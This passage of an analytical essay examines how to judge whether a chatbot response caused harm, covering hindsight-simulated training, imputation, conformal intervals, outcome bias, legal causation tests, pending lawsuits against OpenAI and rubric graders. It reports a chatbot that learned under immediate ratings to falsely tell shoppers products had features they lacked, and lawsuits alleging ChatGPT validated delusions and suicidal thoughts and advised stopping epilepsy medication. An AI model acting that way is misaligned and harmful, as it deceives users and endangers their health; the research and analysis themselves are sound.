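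In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge. A real or simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A language model acting as a world model predicts what happens next, and the rater then compares the conversations. In the experiments, a large open model simulated the user, the world and the rater, and the researchers used its ratings to train two smaller chatbots.

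Their main setting was a shop with three products. The chatbot could see a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a feature she needed scored −1. Otherwise, her score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $800 when the cheapest suitable product cost $600 gave 0.75.

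With immediate ratings, the customers' satisfaction rose during training while their average score fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to make false claims. In one conversation it told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution she wanted, when none of the three did. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and scores rose together, and the chatbot told the same customer that no set met her requirement. Liang and colleagues also report that real people in an online study made better choices with the hindsight-trained chatbot and were more satisfied with it.

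The shop is a good test because the table shows whether each television has 8K resolution, so the researchers can score any purchase, including one the customer didn't make. The chest case has no such table, but Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model helps. It predicts what happens without seeing what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. That is a good argument about flattery, but errors in the world model still affect what the chatbot learns. If the world model treats chest discomfort as nearly always harmless, the simulated week after *a* goes well, and training favours *a*.

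A simulator could reproduce the complication rates of 30% and 10% exactly and still be wrong about individuals, because its count of users harmed by *a* depends on how it links each user's two simulated weeks. That count reflects only the assumption about the link built into the simulator.

Simulated users don't always match real users, even on average. In their medical trial, Bean and colleagues also had language models play the participants, but these simulated conversations did not predict the failures they saw with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated customers with people in four countries who brought retail requests to an AI agent. The agent's success rate changed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations also made hard tasks look harder than they were with real people, and moderately difficult ones look easier.

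This limitation is serious for advice, whose effect depends on what the reader does. A simulated user who always follows clear instructions will call the ambulance after reading that instruction in *b*, but the real user may wait until morning.

### Filling in the blank many times

Y(b) can be treated as a missing entry in a table and estimated by multiple imputation. Software replaces each missing value with a plausible one drawn at random from a model of the data, and repeats this to produce, say, 100 completed tables. If the imputed values for one user barely differ from table to table, the model leaves little uncertainty about her Y(b). Stef van Buuren applies the method to individual effects in the second edition of *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* (2018).

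The software can't estimate the correlation between Y(a) and Y(b) because no row of the data contains both, so Van Buuren has the analyst supply it. Suppose users take an average of 240 minutes to see a doctor under *a* and 150 under *b*, and both distributions are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 45 minutes. Our user received *a* and saw a doctor after 285 minutes.

| Assumed correlation | Average imputed time under *b* | Estimated delay caused by *a* | 95% of imputed delays |
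|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 min | 135 min | 47–223 min |
| 0.5 | 172.5 min | 112.5 min | 36–189 min |
| 0.9 | 190.5 min | 94.5 min | 56–133 min |

If the correlation is high, her long wait under *a* suggests that she would also have waited longer than most under *b*, perhaps because she lives far from a hospital. Her wait gives no reason to expect this if there is no correlation. The same data fit all three rows, so the narrow range in the last row comes from the analyst's confidence about the correlation.

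The same applies to complications. If a user had a complication after *a*, the share of completed tables in which she avoids it under *b* estimates the probability of necessity. Like that probability, the share varies with the analyst's assumption.

An analyst can test part of the model by hiding some known outcomes and checking whether the software predicts them. This shows whether the imputed times under *b* look like real times under *b*. It can't test the correlation, so results are more useful when presented for several values of the correlation, as in the table.

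### What a 95% interval promises

Conformal prediction gives a range for the missing outcome without any assumption about the correlation. Lihua Lei and Emmanuel Candès adapted it for this purpose in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2021). In the simplest version, the analyst builds a model that predicts time to a doctor under *b*, then tests it on 99 other users who received *b* and records how far off each prediction was. If the 95th smallest error is 88 minutes, the interval for a new user is the model's prediction for her plus or minus 88 minutes.

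If the new user is drawn at random from the same population as the 99, her error is equally likely to have any rank by size among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces wide intervals. Under random assignment, a user who received *a* counts as such a draw for the purpose of predicting Y(b). When people's characteristics affect which treatment they receive, Lei and Candès reweight the errors to correct for this, and the guarantee then depends on the weights and on having recorded whatever influenced the choice of treatment.

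If the prediction for our user is 150 minutes, her interval for Y(b) runs from 62 to 238. She waited 285 minutes under *a*, so the delay is between 47 and 223 minutes. This range matches the first row of the table, but the 95% level now holds whatever the correlation is.

The interval's coverage is an average over all users, and it can be lower for some kinds of user. Suppose the correlation really is 0.9. Most users who waited 330 minutes under *a* would also have waited a long time under *b*, so the interval of 62 to 238 minutes contains the true value for only about 64% of them. Coverage is higher among other users, which keeps the average up. This is a problem because the people who ask whether a response harmed them are mostly those who had bad outcomes.

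The same happens with complications. An analyst who predicts "no complication under *b*" for everyone who received *a* is right for 90% of them. But among those who had a complication after *a*, the prediction is right for between 67% and 100%, the same range the trial gave. Accuracy also differs between groups of users divided by symptoms, as in a conditional average effect. With the rates used earlier, the prediction is right for 95% of users without alarming symptoms and only 70% of those with them. Analysts can require 90% coverage in each of these groups, but then the prediction set for users with alarming symptoms will often have to include both possible outcomes, which makes it correct but uninformative.

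### Judging a response by its result

Reviewers often see a response only after something has gone wrong, and the result can influence their opinion of the decision. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His doctor decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. People rated the decision as better when he lived, even though the doctor knew the same facts in both versions.

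*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of these experiments with nearly 700 people recruited online and found the same bias. This time each person saw only one result, so nobody could compare the two versions and infer what the experiment was about.

These ratings are biased because the description included everything relevant to the decision, so the patient's death added no information about the decision's quality. But a reviewer who hasn't seen the response can reasonably learn something from the result. Suppose half of a system's responses are careless and half are sound, and complications follow 30% of the careless ones and 10% of the sound ones.

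| Per 2,000 responses | Complication | No complication |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 300 | 700 |
| Sound | 100 | 900 |
| Share careless | 75% | 44% |

As in the earlier backcasting example, a complication raises the probability that the response was careless from 50% to 75%, but a good week lowers it only to 44%. The complication is more informative because it is rarer. But if only one response in 20 is careless, a complication raises the probability from 5% to about 14%, so most complications follow sound responses.

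Most chatbot advice concerns much smaller risks. Suppose that complications follow 3 in 10,000 careless responses and 1 in 10,000 sound ones, and that half of all responses are careless again. A complication still raises the probability of carelessness to 75%, because complications are three times as likely after careless responses. If there is no complication, the probability only falls from 50% to 49.995%. So a user who follows a chatbot's medical advice once and comes to no harm learns almost nothing about whether the advice was careless.

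Many good results can add up as evidence if they come from the same source. Suppose a system's responses are either all careless or all sound. If complications follow 30% of careless responses and 10% of sound ones, five good results in a row are enough to outweigh one complication. If the rates are 3 and 1 in 10,000, it takes about 5,500 good results. One person will rarely use a chatbot that many times in situations where bad advice could hurt them.

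These calculations are mostly unnecessary if the reviewer can read the response. A doctor can use the user's message and the medical knowledge available that night to judge whether *a* was careless, for example by scoring the text against a written rubric. The result can't bias the doctor's verdict if it is withheld until the verdict is given.

If *a* is the careless response, *b* is the sound one and a coin toss decided which each user received, between 200 and 300 of the 400 complications would not have happened under *b*. For a reviewer who knows only that a user had a complication, the probability that a careless response caused it is therefore between 50% and 75%, and the 75% in the table does not measure that probability either.

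## How courts, regulators, clinicians and AI graders decide single cases

A court hearing a claim over the chest case has to find for one side, so it cannot stop at a range of 67–100%. Regulators and doctors also decide on incomplete evidence, and developers use automated graders to score responses that nobody will follow up. Their rules address different causal questions, and some do not depend on the missing outcome at all.

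### The but-for test

In most injury claims, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's wrongful conduct. Suppose a user received *a* and had a complication, and a careful company would have provided *b*. She passes this but-for test if Y(b) is 0 for her. She must show that this is more likely true than false, a standard called the balance of probabilities or, in American courts, the preponderance of the evidence. The probability of necessity, which is the chance that she passes the but-for test, must therefore exceed 50%.

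The but-for test gives an odd answer when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose the user asks two chatbots, both say it is probably heartburn, and she would have called an ambulance only if both had told her to. Replacing either response with *b* leaves her in bed, so neither is a but-for cause, although together they kept her at home. Courts usually make an exception for such cases. In California, where most of the suits described below are pending, the question is whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, but judges can omit that sentence when there are two sufficient causes.

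In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts also distinguish general causation, which means that the exposure can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, which means that it caused the claimant's harm. A trial of *a* and *b* with complication rates of 30% and 10% would establish general causation, and the dispute would then be about specific causation in the user's case.

### Why courts look for a doubled risk

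Many courts have used the relative risk (RR) to infer specific causation from general causation. If 300 of 1,000 users have a complication under *a*, and 100 would have been expected to have one under *b*, the excess is 200, or 67% of the 300. This share is again 1 − 1/RR, so it exceeds one half only when RR exceeds 2. If every claimant is equally likely to belong to the excess, a relative risk above 2 makes it more likely than not that *a* caused her complication.

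The result depends on which alternative response the court decides the company should have provided. The table compares *a* with *b* and with two milder responses from the section on decisions.

| Alternative to *a* | Complications per 1,000 users | Relative risk of *a* | Excess share | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*: call an ambulance | 100 | 3 | 67% | 67–100% |
| *c*: see a doctor in the morning | 150 | 2 | 50% | 50–100% |
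| Calm: call an ambulance if you have a warning sign | 200 | 1.5 | 33% | 33–100% |

Judged by the excess share, the user wins if a careful company would have given *b*. She loses if giving *c* would have been careful enough, because a probability of exactly 50% does not meet the "more likely than not" standard.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families to show that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. In *XYZ v Schering* (2002), an English court put the relative risk of blood clots from certain contraceptive pills at about 1.7, less than a doubling, and the claims failed. Other courts have been more flexible. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's highest court treated a relative risk of 2 as one piece of evidence among others.

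Sander Greenland and James Robins objected to the threshold in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988) and later papers. Without monotonicity, the excess share is only a lower limit for the probability of causation. Compared with the calm response, *a* may have harmed anywhere from 100 to all 300 of the users, so a relative risk of 1.5 is compatible with any probability from one third to 1. A court that rejects such a claim can fairly say that the user failed to prove causation, but the relative risk does not show that causation was unlikely.

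They also pointed out that the calculation ignores timing. Suppose that 100 of the 300 users would have had a complication under *b* too, but on day six instead of day two. These users count as unaffected because Y is 1 either way, even though *a* brought the complication forward by four days. An exposure that hastens every case of a disease without adding any would have a relative risk of 1 over a long enough period, although it contributed to every case.

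Both points favour claimants, but details about an individual claimant can favour the defendant. Among the users with severe heart damage mentioned earlier, 90% have a complication under *a* and 88% under *b*. For a claimant from this group, the probability of necessity is between 2% and 13%, so she should lose, even though the range for all users starts at 67%.

Across many claims, the threshold also makes total compensation too high or too low. Suppose *a* never prevents a complication. Relative to *b*, it caused 200 of the 300 complications, but a company that loses every case compensates all 300 users. Relative to *c*, it caused 150, but the company compensates nobody. Paying each user in proportion to the probability that *a* caused their complication would make the total match the harm, but it would also compensate people whom *a* did not harm and undercompensate those it did.

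### From groups to one claimant

Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, note that scientists mostly study groups while trial courts must decide about individuals. They divide expert evidence into framework evidence, which states a general finding ("Response *a* triples the risk"), and diagnostic evidence, which applies it to the person in court ("*a* caused this woman's complication"). They argue that courts should use different standards for admitting each kind, because an expert may know the research well without having a tested method for applying it to one person. A statistician could then explain the 30% and 10% risks to a jury without offering an opinion on what caused the user's complication.

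Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014) make a related complaint in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*. Scientific studies mostly concern the effects of causes, but courts often treat them as if they showed what caused a particular effect. A relative risk above 2 can support a finding of causation if the study is sound and the claimant resembles the people in it, but a relative risk below 2 cannot support a finding of no causation. This criticism of the threshold seems right to me, but it does not help a judge who has no other evidence, because the claimant has the burden of proof and still loses.

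The lawsuits against chatbot companies mostly lack even the framework evidence. Nobody has randomly assigned people in a mental-health crisis to different versions of a chatbot and counted the deaths, so the parties have no relative risk to argue over.

### The deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). His estate brought a separate federal suit, alleging that the deaths "would not have occurred but for Mr. Soelberg's 'relationship' with ChatGPT" (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). No court has tested these allegations.

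The sentence has the form of a but-for claim, but the treatment is a relationship that lasted several months and hundreds of hours, and no alternative to it is specified. The legal claims suggest several. The natural comparison for failure to warn is the same chatbot with a warning, and for a design defect it is a chatbot that would have questioned the user's beliefs instead of confirming them. A juror could think that the user would have ignored any warning but that a different design would have saved both lives.

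The complaint also describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe". His readiness could explain why the responses affected him so strongly, but it could also suggest that he might have found support for the same beliefs elsewhere. Legal Newsline reports that the complaint mentions a divorce in 2018 and a struggle with alcohol, which the defence could easily cite as other influences.

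On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause or dismiss the federal suit while the state case went ahead. He wrote that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. He was ruling on the overlap between the two lawsuits and did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

Still, the distinction matters for causation, because a chatbot that defuses suspicions about other people might prevent a killing without changing the risk of suicide. Each death is a separate outcome with its own missing value. Suppose a court found it 60% likely that a safer chatbot would have prevented the first death and 60% likely that it would have prevented the second. Each claim would meet the balance of probabilities standard. But the probability that it would have prevented both deaths could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so a claim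 about the "murder-suicide" as a whole might fail.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His family's law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says the complaint alleges that ChatGPT fostered a psychological dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. In its answer, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it says that to the extent that "any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", his misuse of the product was to blame "in whole or in part".

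Misuse is compatible with the family's but-for claim. A death can have many but-for causes, so even if Adam would have lived had he followed the terms of service, he might also have lived had ChatGPT responded differently. The misuse argument matters more for deciding who should bear responsibility, which California courts can divide between the parties. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, as objecting that Adam engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

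OpenAI's claims about his history bear more directly on the missing outcome. Thubron reports that the company says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, that people he turned to for help had ignored him, and that an increased dose of medication had made his depression worse. If his risk was already high, it is more likely that he would have died whatever the chatbot wrote. But by OpenAI's own account he had lived with such thoughts for about five years, and someone at high risk may also be more susceptible to a bad response. The effect of this evidence also depends on which alternative reply is considered. If people around him did ignore him, a reply that merely sent him back to them might have achieved little, while one that got him to a crisis line might have done more.

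Lawyers for another family make the opposite kind of argument. In a release about three new suits, Tech Justice Law (2026) says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after talking with ChatGPT, had no history of mental-health problems, and that police found no family or emotional cause. Expert witnesses often reason this way, listing possible causes and ruling them out until one remains. The conclusion can be wrong if the list is incomplete, and a police investigation can miss a cause. This reasoning also requires independent evidence that such conversations can lead to suicide in someone who was well.

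### Bowen Wan's epilepsy medication

A suit filed on 27 October 2026 is closer to the chest case. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* describes the complaint by the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision but then gave her a plan to cut her anti-seizure drug to zero in about 25 days. When she reported confusion and missing time, it allegedly attributed them to her brain adjusting. On 11 February she wrote about pain in her head, which it allegedly called "not dangerous". She died on about 12 February. According to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her blood contained little of the drug.

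The question a court has to answer depends on which response is replaced. For the January plan, the question is whether she would have stopped the drug without it. By the time of the last message she had already reduced her dose, so the question there is whether an urgent warning would have brought help in time.

Stopping an anti-seizure drug abruptly can bring on seizures, and uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of sudden death. The low drug level is therefore evidence that the reduced dose contributed to her death. It is weak evidence of whether the text led to the reduced dose, and the chat log is better evidence of that.

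A claim that depends on two causal links can fail even when each link is more likely than not. Suppose a court thinks it 70% likely that another response would have kept a patient on her drug, and 70% likely that the drug would then have kept her alive. The chance that the other response would have saved her in this way is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

### No ruling on causation so far

None of these suits appears to have produced a verdict or a ruling on causation by the end of November 2026. Courts in San Francisco are handling *Raine*, the Adams estate's suit and many others together as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In July, lawyers told the judge that about two dozen suits could become 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expected the litigation to last for years. The judge appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers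 in August, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026). In November, OpenAI was still asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

Mondaq reports that an earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, got past a motion to dismiss but settled before the court reached the merits. A settlement does not establish causation, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. Jurors will decide those facts already knowing that someone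 died, which makes outcome bias more likely.

### Decisions a person "would not have otherwise taken"

Governments can often act without proving what happened to any one user. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. State consumer-protection laws, a common basis for such suits, generally allow penalties for deceptive practices without proof that a particular customer would have been better off without the deception.

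The European Union's AI Act includes a counterfactual test. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take one "that they would not have otherwise taken". That decision must cause significant harm or be "reasonably likely" to do so. Companies that breach the prohibition can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

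Response *a* would probably fall outside the article, because an honest mistake about heartburn is not a manipulative technique. Suppose instead that a chatbot keeps people talking by falsely telling them that hospitals turn away patients with chest discomfort, and that some stay home as a result. A regulator would not have to wait for a complication or prove that a hospital would have prevented it, because the harm only has to be reasonably likely.

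But the article applies "reasonably likely" only to the harm, not to the decision. EU law on unfair commercial practices is looser, since it covers misleading practices that are merely "likely to cause" an average consumer to take a decision he would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, published in February 2025, call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. That sounds easier to meet than proof about one person's decision, although the guidelines do not bind the courts.

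Tappin argues that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to. It could mean no AI at all, another version of the same system, or whatever other information people would have found. Suppose that 40% of users stay at home after using the manipulative chatbot, 25% after using the same chatbot without the false claim, and 45% with no chatbot. If the baseline is the chatbot without the false claim, the claim kept at least 15% of users at home. Fewer users stay at home with the manipulative chatbot than with no chatbot, so with no chatbot as the baseline, these rates don't prove that it kept anyone there.

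The corrected chatbot is the better baseline. The article prohibits a technique only if the technique changes the decision, so the natural comparison is with the same chatbot without the technique. Otherwise a company could excuse a deceptive feature by pointing to the benefits of the rest of its product.

With that baseline, a randomized experiment could show that a technique changes some people's decisions without showing whose. This may be enough for a regulator, because the article covers groups as well as individuals. A user who wants compensation would still have to show that the technique affected her.

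### Scoring a suspected drug reaction

Doctors who suspect that a drug harmed a patient often use a checklist. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo et al., 1981) presented the best-known one, a scale with ten questions on which an unknown answer scores 0. The last column applies the scale to the user who received *a*, treating the response as the drug.

| Question | Yes | No | Chest case |
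|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the event follow the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve after the drug was stopped or an antidote given? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
| Could other causes have produced it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did the blood contain a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
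| Did its severity follow the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the patient react to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | | | 3 |

A total of 9 or more rates the drug as a definite cause of the reaction, 5 to 8 as a probable cause, 1 to 4 as a possible cause, and 0 or less as a doubtful cause. The chest case scores 3, or "possible", even though the trial shows a probability of causation of at least 67%. The scale gives one point for the trial, however large the effect, and takes one away because heart disease can also cause complications. Its labels are not probabilities in the sense that a court uses.

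The scale makes verdicts more consistent. When six doctors and pharmacists judged 63 suspected reactions without it, pairs of them agreed in 38% to 63% of cases. With the scale, agreement rose to 83% to 92%. But nobody knew the right answers, and raters who use the same checklist can all repeat its mistakes.

The World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala uses categories instead of points. Under its WHO-UMC system, a reaction is "certain" only if the timing fits, no disease or other drug can explain it, and its course after the patient stops the drug is plausible. The reaction must also be a recognizable effect of the drug and, where necessary, return when the patient resumes the drug. A reaction is at most "possible" if a disease could explain it equally well.

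Both methods give weight to what happens when a patient stops a drug and then resumes it, which doctors call dechallenge and rechallenge. If a rash fades within days of stopping the drug and returns within hours of the next dose, few people would doubt the cause. This is Holland's scientific solution, so it has the same trouble with lasting effects, such as heart attacks and beliefs that outlast a conversation.

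### Case reports of psychosis after chatbot use

*"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had been sleeping little and taking a prescription stimulant. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief. She recovered in hospital with antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later.

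The relapse is hard to interpret as a positive rechallenge because, before it, she had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant while continuing to use chatbots heavily. Her recovery is just as hard to interpret because she was in hospital and on medication. The report shows that psychosis can appear during heavy chatbot use in someone who never had it before, but not that she would have avoided it without the chatbot.

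The direction of causation can be uncertain too. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep less and talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy use could be a symptom. Chat logs can help doctors here because, unlike records of most exposures, they show when each message was sent. If the user states a delusion before the chatbot mentions anything like it, the chatbot did not introduce the idea, though it may have made it stronger. If the chatbot raises the idea first, that is better evidence of influence.

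*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, and arrived at hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, when a normal level is below 8, and he recovered with treatment. The toxic level and the recovery are strong evidence that bromide caused his symptoms. But the doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not know what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked it themselves what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide, which shows that such a response was possible.

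A more convincing report would describe someone who stopped using a chatbot without changing medication or sleep, improved, and relapsed after going back to it. No doctor could ethically arrange the relapse, but patients do return to chatbots on their own. Neither of these reports shows that pattern. Tech Justice Law's release describes two other plaintiffs with alleged "AI-induced psychosis" as recovering but doesn't report what else changed in their lives.

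### Grading the text

Automated graders can assess a response within seconds, before it has had any effect. *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by 262 doctors. Each rubric lists criteria for the next response, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the response meets. The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total.

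A rubric for the chest message might give 8 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 for explaining which symptoms are dangerous, and subtract 6 for suggesting a harmless cause without mentioning the heart. If *b* meets only the first criterion, it scores 8 out of 10 points, or 80%. If *a* meets only the last, it scores −60%. The scores stay the same whether the user recovers, has a complication or never reads the response.

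This protects the grade from outcome bias and lets graders compare two responses to the same message, though Y(b) is still missing. The rubric reflects what its writers believe about average effects. If they are right that calling an ambulance prevents complications in people with these symptoms, *b* deserves its higher score as a decision, even if it would have made no difference to this user.

Arora and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors' judgments about as well as doctors agreed with each other. This agreement supports using the model to apply a rubric, but it is not evidence that patients do better after responses with high scores.

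*Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) describes a similar way of grading mental-health conversations. With help from clinicians, OpenAI wrote descriptions of desired and undesired behaviour, then tested models on difficult conversations.

| Topic | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
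| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

The percentages are the shares of responses that met OpenAI's standards. Experts who rated responses for the company agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases, so what counted as a good response was partly a matter of opinion. The change from 27% to 92% is large enough to show that the model behaved differently, at least on these conversations, but it does not mean that the update helped 65% of users with such symptoms.

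Doctors have been misled by measurements used in place of outcomes. In the late 1980s, they gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. The randomized Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that patients who took either of two such drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

A rubric could fail in the same way. The blunt response described earlier would earn full marks for urgency, even though 80 in 1,000 users crashed their cars after reading it. The grader could not learn of the crashes by reading responses.
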